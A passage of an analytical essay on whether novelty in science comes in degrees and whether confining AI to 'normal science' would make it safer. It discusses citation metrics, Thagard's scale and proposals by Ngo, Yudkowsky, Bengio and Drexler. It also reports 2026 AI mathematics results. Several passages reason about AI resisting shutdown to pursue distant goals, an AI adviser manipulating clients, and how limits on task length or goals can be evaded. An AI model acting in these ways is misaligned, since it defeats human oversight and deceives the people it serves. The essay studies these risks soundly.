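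| List | Papers | Standard index | Revised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computing) | 38 | 79% | 94% |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 73% | 98% |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 60% | 98% |
| Test of Time awards (computing) | 276 | 55% | 94% |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 40% | 98% |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 26% | 95% |

The standard index does badly. On the last two lists it ranks important papers below ordinary ones more often than above them. The revised index looks much better, but it may succeed largely because important papers receive many citations. Suppose 100 later papers cite one of a new paper's references without citing the new paper, and a tenth of those that cite the new paper also cite the reference. If the new paper has 10 citations, its revised score for that reference is (9 − 1)/110, or about 0.07. If it has 1,000, the score is (900 −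 100)/1,100, or about 0.73. The score rises tenfold although the same share of the citing papers also cite the reference. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references cannot explain their result, but the number of citations is a more obvious explanation.

None of the six lists was compiled to identify revolutions. Larrègue and Gingras cite a 2020 study by Wuestman and colleagues, who found that most breakthroughs answer an existing question and agree with the current literature, which makes them normal science in Kuhn's sense. A better test would use episodes that historians regard as revolutionary. It would be hard to carry out, because most of Kuhn's examples long predate the period the databases cover well, and historians disagree about later cases such as the double helix.

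### Measuring novelty at publication

The disruption index also needs years of later citations, so it cannot identify a revolution while it is happening. Other measures use only the new paper and what came before it. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, scored 17.9 million papers by how unusual the combinations of journals in their reference lists are. They counted how often each pair of journals appears together, then compared this with the number expected by chance:

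z = (observed − expected)/σ

*Novelpy* (2022) explains that the expected number is found by shuffling the citations many times, so that each paper still cites work from the same years but the journals can change. The standard deviation σ measures how much the number varies between shuffles. For example, if two journals appear together 150 times, and the shuffles give 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, then z is 5 and the pair is conventional. A negative z means scientists combine the two journals less often than expected by chance.

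Each paper gets two scores from its list of pairs. The median z measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile shows whether it has some unusual pairs. According to *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, fewer than 4 per cent of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a median below 0, and more than half had a median above 64. The 10th percentile was below 0 for 41 per cent of papers. Dividing the papers at zero is convenient, but it doesn't show that the scale has a gap there. *Displacing Science* (2024) calculates a similar score for 40.9 million articles and describes the distribution as skewed, with outliers, but reports no second cluster.

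Papers that were very conventional overall but contained a few unusual pairs were the most likely to become highly cited, at about twice the average rate. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) found the same relationship in a different database, although the advantage of such papers has shrunk since the 1960s. A paper can therefore be unusually conventional and unusually novel at once, which makes it hard to place research on a single line from normal to revolutionary.

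Uzzi's measure can be calculated on the day a paper appears, but it mainly detects borrowing between fields. An economics paper that applies a standard method from ecology would score as novel without challenging either field. Lavoisier overturned the chemistry of his time largely by arguing with other chemists, so his reference lists might have looked ordinary. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) checks such scores against F1000Prime, a service in which experts recommend and label papers in biology and medicine. This is a sensible test of whether a score matches what specialists find new, but specialists also find plenty of normal science new.

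New wording is another possible sign of novelty. Park and his colleagues found that paper titles now contain fewer word pairs that no earlier title had used. This measure seems closer to Kuhn's later view that revolutions change a community's vocabulary. But Copernicus's followers kept the word "planet" and changed what it applied to, so a count of new words or pairs could easily miss the change.

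### How scientists choose what to study

The sociologist Jacob Foster and his co-authors Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans measured research strategies instead of citations. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), they used millions of abstracts from biomedicine and chemistry to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals if an abstract mentions both. They grouped closely connected chemicals into clusters, then sorted the links in each new paper into five types:

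- A jump introduces a chemical that is new to the network.
- A new consolidation links two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- A new bridge does the same for chemicals from different clusters.
- A repeat consolidation uses a link within a cluster that earlier papers had already made.
- A repeat bridge uses such a link between clusters.

Most research repeated known links, and the proportions changed little over the decades, even though the network grew enormously. Innovative papers received more citations on average, but Foster and his co-authors estimated that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of producing nothing publishable. Winners of major prizes took such risks more often than other scientists.

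The five types have sharp boundaries because the researchers defined them that way, so they cannot show whether there is a gap in nature or in scientific practice. They also do not match Kuhn's distinction. The discovery of neon in 1898 would have counted as a jump, since no earlier paper could have mentioned neon, yet Kuhn considered the discovery normal science.

### Grading changes in concepts

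Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher, proposed a scale in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) that comes closer to what Kuhn was describing. He represented a science's concepts as a network in which some things are kinds or parts of others, and ranked nine ways of changing it. He illustrated the smaller changes with facts about whales, but cases from the history of science fit them as well:

| Degree | Change | Example |
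|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an instance | Herschel's moving object is a planet |
| 2 | Add a rule of little explanatory use | The platypus lives in eastern Australia |
| 3 | Add a rule that helps solve problems | The Joule–Lenz law |
| 4 | Add a part | DNA has two strands |
| 5 | Add a relation between kinds | The platypus is a kind of mammal |
| 6 | Add a concept | Neon |
| 7 | Drop a distinction between kinds | Newton treats natural and forced motion alike |
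| 8 | Move a concept to another branch | The earth becomes a planet |
| 9 | Change the principle of classification | Darwin classifies species by descent |

Thagard thought that revolutions typically involve changes of the last two degrees, which scientists find hard to make one piece at a time. He combined gradations with a difference in kind, since moving a concept to another branch is a different operation from adding one. But his degrees are only ranked. The step from degree 7 to degree 8 may be no larger than the step from 1 to 2, so the ranking does not show a gap either.

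The scale can give very different results from a count of citations. The discovery of the double helix mostly added knowledge about the parts of something biologists already knew, which puts it around degree 4, but it has one of the higher disruption scores. One can grade some proposals as soon as they appear. Anyone who read Copernicus in 1543 could see that he had moved the earth to another branch. Planck's proposal could not have been graded this way in 1900, because he did not yet see how much his quantum would change.

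Thagard applied his scale to famous revolutions, not to a sample of ordinary papers, so he could not say how often each degree occurs. To look for a gap, someone would have to grade all the papers in a field without knowing which later became famous. If one paper in a thousand is revolutionary, a random sample of 1,000 papers has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

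## Which proposals to limit AI depend on a boundary between normal and revolutionary science?

Citation scores cannot identify a scientific revolution while it is happening. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to make AI safer by confining it to normal science, since they would have to classify research before anyone knew its results. Most proposals to limit AI avoid this problem by restricting other things, such as how long a system works on a task or what it can affect.

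### The confinement argument

The case for confining AI to normal science has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To solve a puzzle inside an accepted framework, an AI needs only bounded planning, which ends when it finishes a set task.
2. To invent a new framework, an AI must pursue a distant goal for as long as it takes and choose its own questions along the way.
3. The open-ended pursuit of distant goals is what makes an AI dangerous.
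4. Therefore an AI that does only normal science is safer.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several AI researchers hold something close to one of the premises, but none of those discussed here states the whole argument or puts it in Kuhn's terms. Enforcing the conclusion would also require the recognisability claim, that one can tell normal from revolutionary work while it is going on.

An AI plans towards a goal when it predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and picks the one that serves the goal best. A chess program does this explicitly when it searches through possible moves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network that proposes a move instantly can also plan implicitly, in a way it learned in training.

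Distant goals give an AI reasons to protect itself. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the operators switch an AI off. If its goal takes a day, it will finish 99 per cent of the time, so it would gain almost nothing by resisting. If its goal takes a year, it will finish only about 2.6 per cent of the time. An AI that planned well and cared only about that goal would have a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

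### Where the danger comes from

The third premise has the most support. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can barely act on the world. The AI researcher Richard Ngo came to a similar view in 2021. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he wrote that most of the probability he assigned to catastrophe came from systems trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

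Ngo was writing after a series of online conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepted that bounded tasks help, but in their first conversation, in September 2021, he argued that the danger lies in general problem-solving ability, whether or not the problems are intellectual. He thought that even an AI that learned to chip stone handaxes in a very general way would be close to one that could take over the world.

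He compared this to driving, where training a system to drive red cars well also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. If he is right, an AI that solves hard puzzles within a framework may already have the abilities that make revolutionary science dangerous. A rule confining it to normal science would then restrict its work without removing those abilities.

### How much planning does a puzzle need?

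Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was the best candidate for safe work. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might prove a hard conjecture by combining a huge memory for shallow patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He considered science harder to do safely, for three reasons:

- People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.
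- The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world.
- It may have to design experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose outcome will distinguish between the hypotheses.

The need to design experiments is a difficulty for the first premise, because normal scientists routinely design them. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that only analysed data other people had collected might be less dangerous than one that ran experiments. This distinction is independent of Kuhn's. One AI could find evidence against an accepted theory in old data, while another could plan a long series of experiments to measure a known constant more precisely.

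Ngo suggested that an AI's planning could still be limited to short periods. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days would reason well over that period, but if it ran for a month it would lose track of what it was doing, because its training had never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would hold by itself. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000.

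### Does a new framework need a distant goal?

Yudkowsky also came closest to the second premise. In a later conversation, he and Ngo discussed what it would take to invent nanotechnology, meaning machines built with molecular precision. Yudkowsky thought that science consists of shallow, medium and occasional very deep steps, and that one needs all of them. The deep steps included inventing new ways to represent a question and "throwing away generalizations that governed your previous answers and even your previous questions". That is close to what Kuhn meant by a revolution. Yudkowsky then asked why a system powerful enough to do this would fail to notice itself or the people in the world.

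Ngo and Yudkowsky's example of a limited system was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Ngo suggested that it could do only a small part of the work because it could not generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that it lacked the machinery to invent or use such concepts.

Even so, Yudkowsky ranked tasks largely by how much power over the world they require or provide, which differs from Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science because a novel idea may provide very little power. Engineers might design molecular machines entirely within accepted physics and chemistry, which would make the work normal science, yet he considered it very dangerous to automate. He was much less worried about an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, although the proof might require new concepts.

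Ngo described two accounts of scientific discovery. In one, scientists actively pursue a goal by deciding which hypotheses to consider and how to test them. In the other, they depend on flashes of insight from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's consequences. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false, because flashes of insight come to people who were already looking in sensible places.

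Ngo thought the first picture probably fitted human scientists better but might not fit every AI. He compared discovery to sport, where a coach decides what a player should practise but the player plays almost entirely on trained intuition. The comparison is a good reply to the second premise, because even if someone has to pursue a distant goal for years to create a new framework, as Einstein did with gravity, a person could pursue that goal and use an AI for one short task after another.

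Bengio and colleagues reject the premise more directly. They hold that an AI does not need human-like agency to generate hypotheses or design good experiments, and they propose a system without goals, called Scientist AI, that would do both. One part of it would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Given data D, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is a sum over all the theories T:

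P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose the accepted theory has a probability of 0.9 and gives some experimental result a 20 per cent chance, while a rival has a probability of 0.1 and gives the same result a 95 per cent chance. The system would assign the result a probability of 27.5 per cent. If experimenters then observed it, the rival's probability would rise to about 35 per cent, and a second, independent result of the same kind would raise it to about 71 per cent. The system would have switched frameworks using the same calculation it uses for any other question, without wanting either theory to win.

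The calculation works only if the rival is already among the theories. Inventing that rival may be the hard part of a revolution, perhaps because it takes concepts that nobody has yet. Bengio and colleagues expect their system, Scientist AI, to help by proposing causes that nobody has observed. But they present it as a research plan, so it leaves the second premise open to doubt without showing that the premise is false.

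Others have hoped to separate conceptual work from distant goals. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* suggests building AI assistants that are good at philosophy but work like tools, and using them on conceptual problems that make long-term agents hard to control.

### What the proposals actually limit

The engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed proposal for useful AI without open-ended goals in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a future where many AI systems provide separate services, including the development of new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

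Drexler did not restrict novelty. His example was engineering design, in which an AI discusses requirements with people, generates many candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against those requirements. He called this "creative search" and thought even a superintelligent system could do it safely, since no component would have the task of changing the world to suit itself. He also thought AI could safely automate basic research on AI, because new algorithms need not affect the world until someone builds an application with them. People would set objectives and watch for trouble from outside the process, without having to approve each step.

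He was more worried about what a system's designers optimise it for. Suppose an AI adviser can either recommend a plan worth 10, which the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting, or oversell a plan worth 8, which the client has a 90 per cent chance of accepting. If its designers reward it for results, it will oversell the worse plan, because that plan's expected value is 7.2 (0.9 × 8), compared with 5 (0.5 × 10) for the better one. If they instead score each plan as though the client will accept it, the adviser will recommend the better plan and has no reason to manipulate anyone. This safeguard works equally well whether the plan is routine or revolutionary.

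*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler's report gave the paper's author the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task, though Drexler may not have intended this. A narrow task no longer implies a narrow system, which makes Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars harder to dismiss.

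The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research differently in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He separated empirical work, which experiments can check, from conceptual work, which people must judge mostly by argument, and thought conceptual work would be harder to automate safely. This resembles Kuhn's division because frameworks are conceptual. But Röntgen made a revolutionary discovery by experiment, and philosophers produce many routine arguments. Carlsmith's distinction depends on how people could check a result, not on whether the result would overturn anything.

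The proposals therefore restrict quite different things:

| What the limit restricts | Example | Must someone tell normal from revolutionary research? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The confinement argument | Yes, while the work is going on |
| Length of the task | Ngo's AI that works for hours or days | No |
| Specification of the task | Drexler's bounded services | No |
| Subject matter | Yudkowsky's advice to keep an AI from thinking about dangerous topics it does not need | No |
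| Tools and access to the world | An AI that only analyses existing data | No |
| The system's own goals | Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | No |

Only a limit on novelty needs the recognisability claim. The confinement argument's own third premise is that the danger lies in open-ended goals, so anyone who accepts it can restrict those goals directly and let the system propose any theory.

The other limits also have problems. Bengio and colleagues say that each ingredient of agency is a matter of degree, so the boundary between systems with and without goals may also be vague. They warn that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Someone can also get around a limit on task length by joining many short tasks into a long one. But an operator can measure how long a task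 takes or cut off the internet connection without deciding where normal science ends and revolutionary science begins, which historians still dispute.

Requiring an AI to keep to a precise specification comes closest to confining it to normal science. Specifying a task precisely means stating in advance what would count as a solution, and Kuhn thought that scientists can do this for puzzles because they share a framework. An AI under this limit could not decide that the question was badly posed and replace it, but it could still produce a revolutionary result by accident, as Planck did.

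### How AI companies define research roles

AI companies now describe their systems' research in such terms. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the company's research priorities. The definition covers how long the task is, how well it is specified, and who directs the work, but not how novel the result may be.

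Anthropic grades its own AI research by how much of the work its model Claude does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this research under human supervision. The estimate relied partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The grade depends on who leads the work rather than how radical the research is, so Claude could lead a routine project or contribute a small part of a radical one.

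Both companies are measuring progress in automation, and neither offers its definition as a safety limit. OpenAI's definition would not confine an AI to normal science, because an AI intern could, like Röntgen, discover something revolutionary during an ordinary, well-defined task and still count as an intern.

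## Does a continuum of novelty defeat those proposals?

The objections to Kuhn's divide threaten proposals to confine AI to normal science far more than they threaten limits on task length, tools or goals, which do not rely on the divide. Even a limit on novelty could still work if novelty comes in degrees, since people enforce useful limits on many things that vary smoothly. It is less likely to work if small steps add up, or if nobody recognises a novel result until years later.

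### Choosing a cut-off

If novelty is a matter of degree, anyone who confines an AI to normal science has to choose a cut-off, and nothing in the history of science makes one choice correct. Mathematicians face a similar problem when they grade unsolved problems as tests for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that it relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort problems into tiers of significance. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose another set of problems by a "very personal and subjective judgement".

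Speed limits show why an arbitrary cut-off can still be useful. A car is barely more dangerous at 51 kilometres an hour than at 50, but a limit of 50 still prevents deaths. Getting the number slightly wrong also costs little when the danger rises smoothly. Suppose one could score novelty from 0 to 1, and that allowing research with a score of up to x brought benefits of 10x and expected harm of 10x²:

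net benefit = 10x − 10x²

The best cut-off is 0.5, which gives a net benefit of 2.5. A regulator who chose 0.4 or 0.6 would still get 2.4.

If the harm also jumped by 5 once x passed 0.55, perhaps because research beyond that point requires a dangerous kind of planning, a cut-off of 0.6 would give −2.6. The regulator would then have to place the cut-off much more carefully, but there would be a real boundary to find. Without such a jump, the continuum makes the exact cut-off arbitrary, but it also means that small mistakes in placing it matter little. The continuum is therefore a poor reason to reject cut-offs altogether.

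The comparison with speed limits fails because the police can measure a car's speed as it passes, but nobody has a measure of novelty that identifies a revolution while the research is going on.

### Small steps that add up

A limit on each step does not limit the total. Suppose a framework consists of 100 concepts, and an AI may replace at most three of them in any one project. After 34 projects, it could have replaced all 100, although every project counted as normal science. This doesn't require a plan. If each project replaces three concepts at random, the expected share of original concepts left after n projects is:

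0.97ⁿ

That is about 36 per cent after 34 projects and 5 per cent after 100.

An AI might finish a hundred projects much sooner than human scientists, who might need decades. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by the company's public product ChatGPT Pro. At three hours each, a hundred projects in a row would take less than two weeks. Solving a problem is not the same as revising a concept, but the figure suggests how quickly small changes could accumulate.

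A regulator could prevent slow drift by measuring change from a fixed starting point, such as the framework scientists accepted in 2026, instead of from the previous project. An AI that had already replaced ten concepts would then have to stop, however small its next step was. But the starting point would soon be out of date, because people build on what an AI finds. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that this work has already inspired further developments. Measured from a fixed starting point, ordinary work that builds on such results will eventually look revolutionary, but if the regulator keeps updating that point, the drift could resume.

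### New to whom, and in which layer?

Kuhn held that a change can be revolutionary for one community and routine for another, and recent AI results illustrate this. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true. If the disproof holds, theorists who built on the hypothesis will have to revisit their results, while a biologist who uses existing software may notice nothing.

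On the same day, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms, rests on firm mathematical foundations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* points out that many physicists consider the question almost irrelevant because the theory's predictions already match the data, but mathematicians care about it a great deal. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, which a committee of five physicists wants to check first.

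A rule against revolutionary research must therefore say whose framework counts. Suppose a result has a 1 per cent chance of upsetting each of 200 specialties, independently of the others. The chance that it upsets at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A rule against upsetting even one specialty would then forbid most research of this kind, while a rule that forbids only what upsets every specialty would permit almost everything, including the discovery of oxygen. A regulator could more sensibly name the specialties that matter for safety, such as the study of dangerous viruses. But that would be a limit on subject matter, and it would make sense to apply it to routine research in those fields too.

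The rule must also say which layer of a science it protects. Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An AI that translates known proofs into Lean changes no theory, so a filter for new theories would let it through. But it could change how mathematicians decide what to believe, much as a new instrument changes a laboratory. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that a shortage of proofs could give way to an overload, and he expects mathematicians to need new ways of working.

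The change in method has already caused a new kind of confusion. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, so mathematicians may have a computer-checked proof and a separate explanation that nobody has fully verified.

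For safety, the instruments may matter more than the theory. Faster software for training AI could let developers build much more capable systems without changing the theory of machine learning. One could review each layer separately, and changes in instruments are often easier to notice than changes in concepts. But faster software would be concerning because of what people could do with it, not because it broke with a framework.

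### Screening research before the results are known

AI mathematics shows how easily people misjudge novelty. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. The unit-distance result of 2026 was a real advance, but the mathematician Melanie Wood told Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature already contained very similar ideas, which the AI had not credited. When OpenAI later announced a result on soficity, a question about infinite groups, a mathematician told Scientific American that the press release omitted two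 recent papers that had prepared the way.

In all three cases, people initially overestimated the novelty, and specialists corrected them fairly quickly. A large batch of results is harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to identify the breakthroughs among the October results. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many of them more than 100 pages long. One person assessing a manuscript a week would need about 14 years to get through them all. Some may be impossible to assess as written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

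Even an excellent filter would struggle because revolutions are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 proposed projects are revolutionary, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the normal ones. It would flag 90 revolutionary projects and 4,995 normal ones. The chance that a flagged project is revolutionary would be:

90/(90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

This classifier is better than anything now available. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, it would rank a revolutionary project above a normal one about 98 per cent of the time. Huang and Xie's revised citation index did equally well at identifying Nobel Prize papers, but it needed later citations.

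The operators could make the same classifier more or less cautious by changing the score at which it flags a project:

| Normal projects flagged | Revolutionary projects flagged | Revolutionary projects missed | Share of flagged projects that are revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (0.5%) | 64 | 36 | 11% |
| 4,995 (5%) | 90 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 19,980 (20%) | 98 | 2 | 0.5% |

A defender of confinement can fairly say that a safety filter can be acceptable even if it is wrong about most of what it stops. Airport staff search many harmless bags for each weapon they find, and people accept this because a search takes a few minutes. With the most cautious setting in the table, the AI would miss only two revolutionary projects in 100,000, but people would have to review or give up a fifth of all normal research.

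But the classifier can use only what is in a proposal. Planck and Röntgen set out to do ordinary research, so their proposals would probably have looked routine. Suppose the proposals for half of the 100 revolutionary projects contain no sign of what the work will lead to. The classifier will flag these no more often than it flags normal projects. At the cautious setting, it would catch 49 of the 50 recognisable projects but only 10 of the other 50, missing 41 of the 100.

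There is a good reply to this too. An AI that makes a revolutionary discovery by accident while solving an ordinary puzzle has not pursued a distant goal, so the filter may not need to catch it. But defending the filter this way requires accepting that novelty is not what makes research dangerous.

Operators could also avoid the difficult cases by listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. Even without a precise boundary, translating a published proof into Lean is clearly more routine than inventing relativity. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. An AI limited to clearly routine tasks could still be useful, but it could not work on tasks in the middle of the scale, which include much of the research people most want help with.

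### Limits on time, money and subject matter

Limits that ignore novelty avoid these difficulties but can fail in other ways. In the tests that Adamczewski and Bloom ran, each attempt at a problem had a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and the AI could not use the internet. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, so the researchers enforced the spending limit using an older model's prices. Astra cost about twice as much, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually used $545 to $572. Because spending, unlike novelty, has a unit, the researchers could later recalculate every cost from the amount of text the model had processed, and they discounted one solution that had exceeded the budget.

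Small amounts of time and money also add up. The 68 attempts in Astra's official run together cost roughly $20,000, and further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to more than $220,000. An operator can cap the total as well as each attempt, provided all the attempts go through the same account.

A time limit also stops some important work regardless of how novel it is. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. A 72-hour limit would have interrupted that work, unless someone divided it into shorter tasks, but would have allowed a typical result from the October release. Long tasks may well be more dangerous than short ones, but a task's length is weak evidence of whether it will overturn a framework.

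At least one company already restricts research by subject. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited what its model Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. Subjects have vague boundaries too, since a better statistical method may also improve AI. But one can usually judge a project's subject from its description, before anyone knows the result.

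### Does the need for planning rise gradually with novelty?

The value of a limit on novelty depends on an empirical question that the history of science cannot answer. The question is how much more open-ended planning an AI needs as its research becomes more novel. There are at least three possibilities:

- The need rises gradually. Any cut-off then buys some safety at the cost of some discoveries, and its exact position matters little.
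- The need jumps at some level of novelty. A cut-off just below that level would then work very well, and one just above it would fail.
- The need depends on something else, such as how clearly someone has specified the task. A limit on novelty would then stop useful research without making the AI much safer.

A continuum of novelty is compatible with all three proposals. The need for planning could change abruptly even if novelty rises gradually, just as water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature. A sharp divide between normal and revolutionary science, however, would be useless for safety if both required the same amount of planning.

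Researchers could test this by having experts grade problems for novelty in advance and then giving them to the same AI under different restrictions. In one condition, the AI might have to start afresh every hour, while in another it could keep notes, set its own subgoals and work for a week. If the restriction hurts the AI more and more as novelty increases, the need for planning rises gradually, but if the restricted AI's performance collapses at a certain grade, the need jumps. The problems would also have to be equally difficult, or the experimenters might mistake the effects of difficulty for those of novelty. That would be hard to arrange, since nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is.

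Adamczewski and Bloom mention one result that comes close to such a test. On OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, researchers compared a simple AI agent with one that also had a to-do list, a persistent memory and the ability to delegate work. The extra tools made no difference to the number of conjectures solved. This is mild evidence that solving an open problem need not require elaborate planning. The evidence is limited because a model can plan without a to-do list, and because the mathematical importance of those conjectures is uncertain.

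### Solving problems that others have posed

The best-controlled evidence about what AI research produces comes from Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, which Epoch announced in September 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, aiming for the most interesting and apparently most difficult. An AI had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean to succeed. In the official run, which allowed one attempt at each conjecture, Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

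In further attempts, which differed in their budgets and set-ups, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 | 27 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 | 5 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 | 8 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

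Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form one such set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be made as small as one likes.

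The result contradicts what Erdős expected for most of his life, but it doesn't replace a framework. It answers an old question with linear algebra, and Bloom could restate the argument using lattices, another familiar part of mathematics. In Kuhn's terms, it is an excellent piece of normal science. Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about the general case, because a small change in existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and experts need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea.

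Lean does set one sharp boundary. The checker accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond its three standard ones and establish exactly the statement Bloom approved, so an AI cannot succeed by changing the question or the rules of logic. This literally confines the AI to a framework, but the AI can still invent new concepts, since mathematicians can define almost any concept within the same axioms. Experimental science has no such checker, because its results depend on the world as well as on rules of inference.

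Outside the benchmark, progress was much faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page about the same benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or about 9 per cent. It has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so nobody can check whether problems that needed new ideas were harder for it.

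Mathematicians have also not checked all the published results. At first, only 127 of the 372 came with Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release, because a wrong sign invalidated a central argument, and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

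A Lean proof also shows only that a result is true, not how novel it is. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all have a real part of exactly ½, and the release includes a claimed proof by OpenAI's model that none has a real part above ⅞. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal. But the result would be progress on a question from 1859, towards the answer most mathematicians already expected. So if the proof is correct, it is extremely important but need not have changed any framework.

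Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, an AI can choose some of its own questions without the long pursuit of a distant goal that the confinement argument's second premise requires. But a specific new question is far from a new framework, and it is unclear how the model would have come up with the problems.

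### Open-ended questions inside an accepted framework

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on a different kind of research. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how language models adopt personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables can handle. For each question, the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to find an answer and write a paper, with $3,000 for its own computing and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

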